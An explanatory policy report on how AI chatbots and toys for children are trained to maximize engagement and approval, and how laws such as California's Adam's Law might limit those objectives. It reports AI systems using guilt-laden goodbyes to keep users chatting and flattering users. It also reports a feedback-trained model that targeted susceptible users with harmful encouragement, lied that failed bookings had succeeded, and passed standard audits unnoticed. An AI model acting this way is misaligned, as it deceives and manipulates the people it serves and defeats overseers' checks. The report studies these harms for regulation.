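# Regulating the optimization objectives of AI products aimed at children

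## What an AI product is trained to maximize, and where a law can act on it

An AI product's optimization objective is the measure that a company trains the product to increase or uses to choose between versions of it. For a chatbot, that measure might be the ratings people give its answers, the length of their sessions, or the share of users who come back the next day. Children use many AI products, including talking toys, reading tutors, apps that make up bedtime stories, and general chatbots such as ChatGPT. A law can regulate what these products say or what data they collect. It could also regulate the optimization objective itself. Whether that is wise or workable depends on how companies build these systems.

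### From text to a chatbot

A chatbot starts as a large language model, a network of adjustable numerical connections. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a staff analysis for California legislators, describes the first stage of training, usually called pretraining. Developers give the network an incomplete sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it predicts the next one, and the training software adjusts the connections to reduce the error. The objective of pretraining is therefore accurate prediction, which does not involve users.

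Users become relevant at the next stage, post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from this stage. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company post-trains ChatGPT. Developers first tune the model on examples of ideal responses. Then they give it prompts, rate its responses, and update it to make highly rated responses more likely. The ratings they choose, and the weight they give each, shape how the finished chatbot behaves.

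People cannot rate every response by hand, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, lay out the standard recipe. Human raters see pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer then fits a score r to each answer so that

probability that raters prefer A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

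where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives about 73 percent, and a lead of two gives about 88. The scores come only from what raters chose. If raters tended to pick the warmer answer over the more accurate one, warmth earns points.

### A reward as a weighted sum

Developers often combine several measures. For a homework tutor, a simple reward could be

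r = a × h + b × p.

Suppose the reward for one reply is r = ah + bp, where h is how helpful raters would judge the reply, p is the estimated probability that the child opens the app again tomorrow, and a and b are weights that the developer picks. A child asks about fractions. One reply explains the step and stops (h = 0.8, p = 0.5). Another explains it a little less well, then adds lavish praise and a teaser about tomorrow's surprise (h = 0.7, p = 0.7). With a = 1 and b = 0, the plain reply scores higher, 0.8 to 0.7. If b is raised to 0.6, the reply with the teaser scores higher, 1.12 to 1.10, and training makes replies like it more common. A law that forbade engagement terms in training would require b to be zero.

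Meta has published a reward of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The reward gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and added the predicted chance that a user would tap a heart on the reply, at weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. In a live test, the version with a weight of 0.1 on hearts drew 9.7 percent more hearts than the version without the term, and the version with a weight of 0.3 drew 28 percent more. Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight on hearts rose.

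The same team listed a user's return the next day as another signal that developers could use. It chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. Users whose share of hearted replies on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a product probably both heart more replies and return more often. It still makes a rule harder to draft, because a developer can set b to zero and go on rewarding something that rises and falls with p.

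### Choosing between versions also optimizes

Training usually produces several candidate models, and the company has to pick one. A common method is the A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the results. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

Suppose b was zero all through training, and the company then releases whichever of ten candidates brings the most children back the next day. It has optimized for return visits anyway, by choosing where it might have adjusted. Shapira and colleagues analyse a small-scale relative of this procedure, best-of-N sampling, in which software draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. They prove that the frequency of any trait changes by

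N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where g marks whether an answer has the trait, U is the answer's rank by reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. Traits that are common among the top-ranked answers therefore spread, and a larger N reaches further into the extremes. Engineers do not draw whole chatbots at random, so the formula carries over to A/B tests only loosely, but the direction is the same.

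The effect can build up over repeated rounds of selection. Suppose the share of children who return the next day varies by chance between candidate versions, following a bell curve with a mean of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten candidates will then beat the mean by about 3 points on average. If engineers build each new set of ten from the previous winner, the return rate will be near 65 percent after five rounds, even though no reward includes an engagement term. Real gains would be smaller, because tests are noisy and easy improvements run out.

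A company may not need a live test. Han and colleagues found that their reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the hearts that ten successive models received from real users. They propose using the score, alongside other checks, to block releases that would lower it.

The best-known case of selection by user response is an update to ChatGPT in April 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI used intelligence and safety scores to narrow many candidates to a handful, then tested those with users. Four employees said one version stood out, partly because people were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone objected that this version flattered users, but OpenAI released it. OpenAI's own account confirms that the company gave more weight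 to good results with test users than to testers' doubts. The update was not purely a case of selection, because OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward.

### Why a proxy comes apart from its target

Return visits are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the company or the parent wants. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This is reasonable evidence, since a tutor that no child ever reopens is probably a bad one.

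Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, a library might give a prize to the child who finishes the most books over the summer. Before the prize, the number of books a child finished was a fair guide to how much they read. Once there is a prize, children have a reason to choose thin books, and they can finish more books while reading less.

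One way to see why is to treat any proxy score as the true value plus a gap. Among ordinary options, the true value may account for most of the differences in score, so the proxy ranks them fairly well. A search for the highest scores also favours options with a large gap, and the gap is often easier to increase than the true value. When Han and colleagues optimized too strongly for predicted hearts, their model began closing conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!"

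A developer who tests a reward with weak optimization may miss a bad trait that strong optimization could make more common. Shapira and colleagues show that weak optimization makes a bad trait more common if answers with that trait earn a higher reward on average. Strong optimization can do so even when those answers earn less on average, provided a few of them score extremely high.

Sycophancy is the most studied failure of this kind in chatbots. It is the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. Shapira and colleagues measure a narrow form of it, how often a model endorses a false belief conveyed in the user's message. Anthropic has used a broader test for its chatbot Claude, described in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog in May 2026. Its classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when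 challenged, praised in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and in 25 percent of those about relationships.

*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models optimized for users' well-being, treats sycophancy as a predictable result of rewarding affirmation, which does well in short evaluations but can serve the user poorly later. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that fixing the problem requires changing the objective, because better instructions will not be enough. If that is right, it gives lawmakers a reason to address the objective too. OpenAI's experience only partly supports this argument. The company first changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which by OpenAI's account quickly removed much of the harm, but it still withdrew the model afterward.

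### Products made for children and products children use

A rule can cover products directed to children, such as a talking toy or a story app for six-year-olds, because their makers know the audience from the start. General products are harder to cover. Adam Raine, a California teenager, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. He later talked with it about suicide, and his parents sued OpenAI after his death. A rule limited to products made for children would not have covered the chatbot he used.

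California's laws define the products they cover by what those products can do. They apply to companion chatbots, roughly those able to sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. The statutory definition, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, requires human-like responses and a system "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The committee's staff count ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as possible companion chatbots. An AI tutor that remembers a child and chats about her day could also be covered. The laws exclude customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants, such as a kitchen speaker that sets timers.

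Under SB 243, California's first companion chatbot law, the special duties toward minors apply only when the operator knows that the user is one (Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*). A company that never asks users' ages has few such duties. Its successor, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, which the governor signed in September 2026, closes that gap by requiring operators either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong 2026, *Adam's Law*). Most of the new duties begin in July 2027.

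An operator that learns a user is twelve can turn off memory for that account or instruct the chatbot to stop flattering, but it cannot undo the model's training for one account. Ratings and A/B tests from users in general have already shaped the model. Meta's heart predictor, for example, learned from a million examples drawn from its assistant's ordinary traffic. To obey a limit on the objective that protected only children, the operator of a general chatbot would have to train and select a separate version for them or change the objective for everyone.

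### Five kinds of rule

Laws can act at several points between the training data and the harm. The table gives an example of each kind of rule. The behaviour, input and amount rules come from Adam's Law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), and the objective rule is invented.

| Kind of rule | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective rule | What a company may, must or must not train or select a system to maximize | No company may train or select a tutor to make children more likely to return the next day |
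| Behaviour rule | What a product does or says, whatever its objective | Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot flattering a child excessively |
| Input rule | What data a system may use | A chatbot's memory of a child's past conversations is off by default |
| Amount rule | A number, such as minutes of use | By default a child gets one hour per session and two hours per day |
| Outcome rule | Liability for harm, however it came about | A family sues a chatbot's maker under product liability law |

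The objective rule would stop the company from using return visits to reward the teaser in training or to choose between versions of the fractions tutor. A behaviour rule restricts the teaser itself. Adam's Law, for example, requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from suggesting that a child "needs to return frequently", whether or not anyone trained it to do so. The daily limit allows the teaser but caps how long a child can use the tutor.

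Some input rules also make it harder to optimize for certain outcomes. Adam's Law, for example, restricts the use of a child's personal information to purposes such as providing the service and keeping users safe. A company that may not use records of a child's return visits will struggle to optimize for those visits. The text leaves unclear whether training a reward model on a child's reactions counts as providing or maintaining the service.

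Outcome rules depend least on how the product was developed. After 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III died by suicide, his family sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI in Florida. The judge let the case go ahead on a product liability theory, and the parties later settled, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Adam's Law also lets a child sue for actual harm, but only if the harm results from a breach of certain duties in the law. If the operator had met all of those duties, a child harmed by its chatbot would have to sue under another law.

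## Chatbots trained on engagement and approval

A legal limit on the optimization objective is worth having only if the objective changes how a chatbot treats people. The most direct published test on real users comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. In 2023, the company's researchers described their attempts to make its chatbot more engaging.

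### Chai's engagement experiment

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, based their training labels on user behavior because paying people to rank replies is slow and expensive. They assumed that a reply was engaging if the user kept chatting after it, and that the last one or two replies before the user left were not engaging. In a conversation with ten chatbot replies, for example, they might label the first eight as 1 and the last two as 0. They also tried labeling a reply as bad if the user pressed a button to get a different one, and using labels based on star ratings.

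The team then trained a reward model to predict these labels but did not change the chatbot itself. Each time a user sent a message, the chatbot produced four candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the user saw the reply with the highest score. This is best-of-N sampling, the procedure that Shapira and colleagues analyse, with N set to 4.

To measure the effect on retention, the researchers gave the chatbot, with or without a reward model, to separate groups of at least 10,000 new users. They tracked who was still using the app over thirty days. The table shows the gains over the same chatbot without a reward model.

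| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

More data increased the effect on conversation length. With 12 million labelled replies, conversations were about 51 percent longer, and the paper's abstract gives a maximum increase of 70 percent.

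The reward model that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Rewarding replies that users did not reject barely lengthened conversations but improved retention twice as much. A law that banned only training for longer sessions would therefore still have allowed Chai to use the reward that brought more people back. None of the company's measures shows whether users were better off, and the paper does not give their ages.

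The experiment's chatbot had 6 billion parameters (adjustable connections), which is tiny by current standards, and the reward model only filtered replies that the chatbot would have produced anyway. Irvine and colleagues described this filtering as a first step toward training the chatbot directly on the reward, and they planned to keep retraining both models on new conversations. Larger companies have since used users' reactions in training itself, including Meta with predicted hearts and OpenAI with thumbs-up ratings.

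### Companion apps and goodbyes

Chai's main label counts the last reply in a conversation as a failure, even if the user left because dinner was ready. A reply that wishes the user good night therefore usually counts as a failure, while one that draws the user back into the chat counts as a success.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user on six popular companion apps, exchange four messages with a character, and then say goodbye. They collected 200 responses from each app and sorted them by hand. Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the responses used at least one manipulative tactic, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?") or a hint that the user was about to miss something. The rate was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness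 companion called Flourish, produced no such responses.

The researchers then tested these lines on people. They recruited 1,178 adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, and analysed results from 1,161 of them, whose average age was 42. When participants said goodbye, the companion answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative lines from the audit. After the plain farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four lines also kept people longer than the plain farewell did, but by less.

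In its later experiments, Chai labeled a reply 1 (engaging) if the user sent at least two more messages, and 0 otherwise. Based on the numbers above, the teaser would often get a 1, while the plain farewell would almost always get a 0.

De Freitas and colleagues found that enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Curiosity explained the effect of the teaser, and anger explained part of the extra messages that all five lines drew. One companion pretended to grab the user by the arm, and some participants wrote back to complain ("weirdo..."). Among the participants who kept writing and whose chats the researchers read, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. A company that measures engagement by counting messages would include all of these replies. In a further experiment, the tactics also made people more likely to say they would quit the app, and needy or coercive lines had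 the largest effect. A company that optimized for retention over a month might therefore drop those lines and keep the teasers.

The reason the apps behave this way is less clear. De Freitas and colleagues point to Flourish, which runs as a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras, as a sign that commercial incentives matter, but Flourish is only one app. Chai, which is documented to have trained its chatbots for engagement, had the lowest rate among the other five, although it may have changed its methods by 2025. Clingy lines could also come from romantic fiction in the training data or from instructions written for a particular character.

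*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists eight possible causes of such traits. One is a misaligned objective, and the paper's example is XiaoIce, a companion chatbot that its developers explicitly optimized for an engagement metric. Others include the training data and the wish to make a character believable. The paper presents these links as hypotheses for others to test. If several of these hypotheses are correct, limiting the objective would remove one source of clingy behaviour and leave the others.

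Some of the pressure to stay comes from outside the conversation. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) audited the interfaces of five widely used companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher followed a script through each app, first as a new user, then trying all the free features, and finally as a paying subscriber. Other team members annotated recordings of these sessions for dark patterns, which are interface designs that benefit the company at the user's expense.

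Researchers found dark patterns aimed at increasing spending or engagement in all five apps they studied. Linky has daily tasks and slot-machine games, and it sends users unprompted messages from strangers who may be characters or people. When a user closes a chat in HiWaifu, a pop-up suggests similar characters to talk to. A designer can add features like these without training any model, so a rule that covered only model training would miss them. Extending the rule to A/B tests would at least stop the company from keeping a pop-up because it raised usage.

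### The GPT-4o update

Approval is a separate signal from engagement, since a user can like an answer and close the app, or dislike it and stay to argue. The best-documented case of a company giving approval too much weight is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company chose partly because test users returned to it more often.

OpenAI introduced the new reward for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alongside changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea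 had potential.

None of OpenAI's several layers of checks stopped the update. The results of automated behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers found the model slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. The A/B test could not have shown whether the model was sycophantic, because it recorded whether people liked the model, and people tend to like flattery.

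OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25, and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

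These changes affect how OpenAI checks a model more than what it rewards. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval. It is probably a better proxy, because users have time to discover that the advice was bad, but someone who depends on a flattering chatbot may also report being satisfied for months.

The rollback restored a version from late March that, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, was among those OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less, and some people complained that they had lost a friend. The company kept GPT-4o available for those who wanted it, then set its retirement for February 13, 2026. By then 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people, and some of them protested. Once users are this attached to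 a model, correcting its objective takes away something they value.

### When only a few users are susceptible

OpenAI noticed its mistake within days because the flattery was obvious and reached everyone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies a case that would be harder to spot. The researchers took a small open model from Meta that already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings.

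Some of the simulated users told the chatbot, which was acting as a therapist, that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. Others asked it to book a trip using a tool that always failed, and gave it poor ratings when it admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and telling users that their bookings had gone through.

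Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most of the simulated users gave sensible ratings, but a few rated harmful encouragement highly, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The same thing happened when the descriptions did not call these users gullible.

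The model earns the most reward by telling the two groups apart, because encouraging everyone would lose the approval of the 98 percent and encouraging no one would lose the approval of the susceptible 2 percent. A tester who read 100 conversations at random would expect to find only two with susceptible users. The model trained this way also scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to audit an objective from the outside.

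The team tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the failed booking and began talking customers out of booking.

The simulation shows that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but not how often commercial training does. The simulated users were cruder than real ones, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, though the researchers found similar results with other models of up to 27 billion parameters. They did not simulate children, but a child's spelling, school topics and questions give a model plenty of clues about age. If children reward flattery or secrets more readily than adults do, training on ratings from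 the general public could teach a chatbot to behave worse with them, even though they are a small share of its users.

### How people respond to flattery

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots that flatter users affect their judgment. They first measured how often 11 leading models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher on average. Even the least sycophantic model was 38 points above the human rate, according to The Decoder. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They selected posts in which the community had judged the poster to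 be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

The study's best-known figure, that AI affirms users 49 percent more often than people do, appears to be an average of these two gaps, which would make it a difference in percentage points. In the debate over California's chatbot law, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators that AI validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than humans did. But Stanford University (2026), where most of the researchers work, reports the figure for the general advice and the Reddit posts. The models endorsed the harmful acts described in a separate set of statements 47 percent of the time, and the study gives no human rate for comparison.

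Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, whose average age was 38. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a version that took their side, and half got one that disapproved of what they had done. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of the chatbot's answers 9 percent higher and their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher.

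The other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves in a written scenario, found larger effects on judgment. They also tested two remedies a lawmaker might consider: making the reply sound less human and telling people it came from an AI. Neither significantly reduced the effect. This suggests a disclosure rule would do little to counter flattery's influence.

The study had no neutral chatbot, so part of the gap may come from the effect of being criticized. Participants reported whether they intended to return, but the researchers didn't check whether they did. The researchers deliberately made the agreeable chatbot sycophantic, so the experiments show how sycophancy affects people but not how much sycophancy comes from training on approval. The participants were adults, and the results may not apply to a 12-year-old who has fallen out with a friend. Whether they do matters because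 nearly a third of US teenagers in a survey cited by Cheng and colleagues had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious.

### Whether engagement tracks usefulness

Companies reply that people come back to products that help them. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) makes a version of this argument. It says the company does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether users leave having done what they came for. It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it also says that OpenAI still tracks return visits, and that people ChatGPT helps will choose to keep subscribing.

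Chai's results give this argument some support. Its retention rose more when it rewarded replies that users found acceptable than when it rewarded replies that kept them talking, so people return at least partly for quality. But flattery also brings them back. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the flattering chatbot, which had made them less willing to apologize, and the sycophantic GPT-4o update did well on daily return. A company therefore can't tell from a higher return rate alone whether it has built a better chatbot or a more flattering one.

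Heavy use is not a clear sign of benefit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may turn to chatbots more, but even then, a company that optimized for heavy use would give extra weight to the preferences of its most vulnerable users.

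A company's stated objective can also conflict with its business targets. In October 2025, two months after OpenAI published its statement, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer model was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI could have pursued that goal through better answers, advertising or new features, without rewarding a model for return visits. But a team with such a target has a strong reason to choose whichever version of a chatbot more people open the next day.

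## Children's attachment to characters, toys and chatbots

The participants in the experiments on flattery and clingy goodbyes were adults, and children may respond differently. Children form bonds with characters from a very young age. Psychologists studied those bonds for decades before chatbots became common, and some of their findings are encouraging.

### From television hosts to machines that answer

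In 1956 Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl coined the term "parasocial interaction" for the imaginary exchange between a television host and the audience at home. They wrote that viewers developed a "seeming face-to-face relationship" with the host (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Attachment to Media Characters*). A parasocial relationship is the lasting form of this, a one-sided emotional bond with a character, celebrity or machine, like that of a four-year-old who saves Elmo a seat at dinner. AURA Lab's *Parasocial interaction* notes that Horton and Wohl relied on observation of radio and television rather than experiments. They thought the performer controlled the relationship and that it could not develop on both sides.

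A chatbot fits this description less well because it replies to the user. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) names three features that make a bond with a chatbot feel mutual. The chatbot's replies depend on what the user has just said, it carries details from one conversation to the next, and it seems to have a personality of its own. Researchers disagree about whether "parasocial" is still the right word for such a bond.

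The old description is still right that the performer's side controls the relationship. A television host says the same thing to every child and cannot find out that one of them watches longer when he mentions her dog. A chatbot with a memory can mention the dog, and if the company trains it to increase return visits, such remarks can become more common.

### When attachment helps children learn

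Toddlers usually learn less from a video than from a person showing them the same thing. In *Toddlers' Learning From Socially Meaningful Video Characters*, Lauricella, Gola and Calvert (2011) tested whether a familiar character could narrow the gap. They divided 48 toddlers aged 21 months into three groups. One group watched Elmo fit cups inside one another in order of size. Another watched the same lesson from DoDo, a character from Taiwan whom American toddlers did not know, and the third saw no video. When the toddlers tried the cups themselves, only those who had watched Elmo did better than those who had seen no video.

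Elmo might simply be a better teacher than DoDo, so the group next had toddlers form a bond with DoDo. Gola, Richards and colleagues (2013) gave 18-month-olds a DoDo toy and DoDo videos for three months. By 21 months, these toddlers could learn the cup task from DoDo too, and those who nurtured the toy more during play tended to do better.

Calvert, Richards and Kent (2014) tested the same idea with an interactive plush toy. Some toddlers got a toy programmed with their own name and favourite things, and others got a generic one. After three months, the toddlers with the personalized toy learned more from its video than toddlers who had neither toy nor video, while the generic toy made no clear difference.

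Calvert's later work used characters that respond to children. In *Young Children's Mathematical Learning From Intelligent Characters* (2020), Calvert, Putnam and colleagues had 217 children, whose average age was just under five, play a maths game with an animated character. Children who felt closer to the character, and who talked about the maths with it more, answered faster and more accurately. That is a correlation, and able children may both talk more and answer faster. But the team also experimentally varied the character's replies, and children did better on a follow-up task with physical objects when the replies depended on what the child had said.

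Voice assistants can produce a similar benefit. Xu, Aubele and colleagues (2022) read stories to 117 children aged three to six. For some children, an adult or a voice assistant stopped to ask questions about the story and responded to the answers. The questions improved comprehension, and the assistant did about as well as the adult.

These experiments were small, and almost all the families in the 2020 study had college-educated parents, but the results are still evidence against any rule that treats attachment itself as the harm. Using a child's name, remembering her favourite food and responding to what she said all appear in this research as aids to learning, and all of them could also make her more likely to come back the next day. The researchers judged their characters by whether children could put the cups in order or do the sums. A company that used the same test to choose between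 versions of a tutor would probably keep some warmth, because it helps children learn, but would have no reason to make them feel guilty about stopping at bedtime.

### What children think the machine is

Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) asked 127 children aged four to eleven about Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. The children credited Alexa with more human-like thoughts and feelings than Roomba, though few thought either could feel a tickle or a pinch. Most said it would be wrong to hit or yell at either machine.

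Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spend about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot controlled by hidden researchers. An adult then interrupted a game and put Robovie in a closet while it said this was unfair. Most of the children said afterwards that Robovie had feelings, could be a friend and deserved fair treatment. The 15-year-olds believed this less than the younger children, but more than half still saw the robot as a social being with a mind.

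The belief that a machine has feelings weakens with age but doesn't disappear. This belief may also matter less than it seems. Namvarpour and colleagues analysed Reddit posts that appeared to come from teenagers and found that users who knew their companion was artificial still felt guilt, obligation and grief. A teenager probably knows she is talking to a machine without needing a label, and the label may mean very little to a five-year-old.

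### AI toys

Companies now sell plush animals and small robots that use language models to hold open-ended conversations. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of several of these toys in its annual *Trouble in Toyland* report. Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual fetishes in detail. FoloToy suspended sales and OpenAI cut off the company's access, but the bear was back on sale within weeks.

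PIRG's testers also found that toys could act dismayed when a user said it was time to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found the same behaviour in companion apps for adults, but children may believe that the toy is sad. The testers were adults posing as children, and they tried only a few toys, so the results don't show how often such toys do this or how a child would react.

The toy also complicates a rule on optimization objectives, because FoloToy did not train GPT-4o. It wrote the bear's instructions, chose the model and could have tested versions on families. A limit that applied only to toy makers would cover those choices but not the model's training, while a limit on the model's developer would have to cover a system built for everyone.

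### How many children confide in chatbots

The most widely quoted figures on teenagers come from Common Sense Media, a US organization that reviews media for families and campaigns on children's safety. Robb and Mann (2025) surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for the organization's report *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*. Of those surveyed, 72 percent had tried an AI companion, and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month.

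These numbers rest on a broad definition of AI companions, which covered Character.AI and Replika, and also ChatGPT if a teenager used it as a companion. Only 9 percent of the teenagers used or saw an AI companion as a friend or best friend, and 8 percent used one for romantic or flirtatious conversations. Many more, 46 percent, thought of it as a tool. Among users, 80 percent spent more time with real friends than with AI companions, and 6 percent spent less. A third of users had at some point chosen the AI over a person for a serious conversation. This was about a quarter of all the teenagers surveyed.

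Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and found that 58 percent of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot. Among children who used any AI, 29 percent of those aged 9 to 12 had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, compared with 39 percent of those aged 13 to 15 and 48 percent of those aged 16 and 17. Only 5 percent of all the children surveyed said they would talk to a chatbot first about their feelings, but the figure was 16 percent among the least happy children and 2 percent among the happiest.

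In the largest study, researchers led by Kamilla Bonnesen and Tracy Vaillancourt surveyed 39,761 students in grades 4 to 12 at schools in Ontario, Canada. About 21 percent had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or advice about relationships, according to the University of Ottawa's summary, *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*. Horváth (2026), in *Titkos pszichológus a zsebben*, describes for Hungarian parents a US survey of people aged 12 to 21 by the research institute RAND. In November 2025, 19.2 percent of respondents had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, up from 13.1 percent in February, and 63 percent of those who had sought it had told nobody.

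The UK's communications regulator published its latest survey, *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, in November 2026. According to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), 53 percent of the users aged 8 to 17 had used chatbots for schoolwork, and 9 percent for company or someone to talk to.

| Survey | Who answered | What they had done | Share |
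|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | US, ages 13–17 | Used or seen an AI companion as a friend or best friend | 9% |
| Common Sense Media | US, ages 9–17, AI users | Discussed feelings or personal problems | 37% |
| University of Ottawa | Ontario, grades 4–12 | Sought help with feelings or relationship advice | 21% |
| RAND | US, ages 12–21 | Sought mental health advice | 19% |
| Ofcom | UK, ages 8–17, chatbot users | Used a chatbot for company or someone to talk to | 9% |

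The answers range from 9 to 37 percent largely because the questions differ. A girl who asks ChatGPT why her friend has stopped speaking to her belongs in the second row and probably the third, but she might not say she used it for company. A law that covers only products sold as companions would miss most of these conversations.

### Teenagers who struggled to stop

Surveys count users but give little detail about what a strong attachment is like. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) examined 318 posts from a forum about Character.AI, written by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started using the chatbots for fun or for comfort during a bad period, then described signs that psychologists associate with behavioural addiction, such as needing more time with the chatbot, feeling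 distressed without it, and quitting and relapsing. Some reported lost sleep, worse grades and strained relationships.

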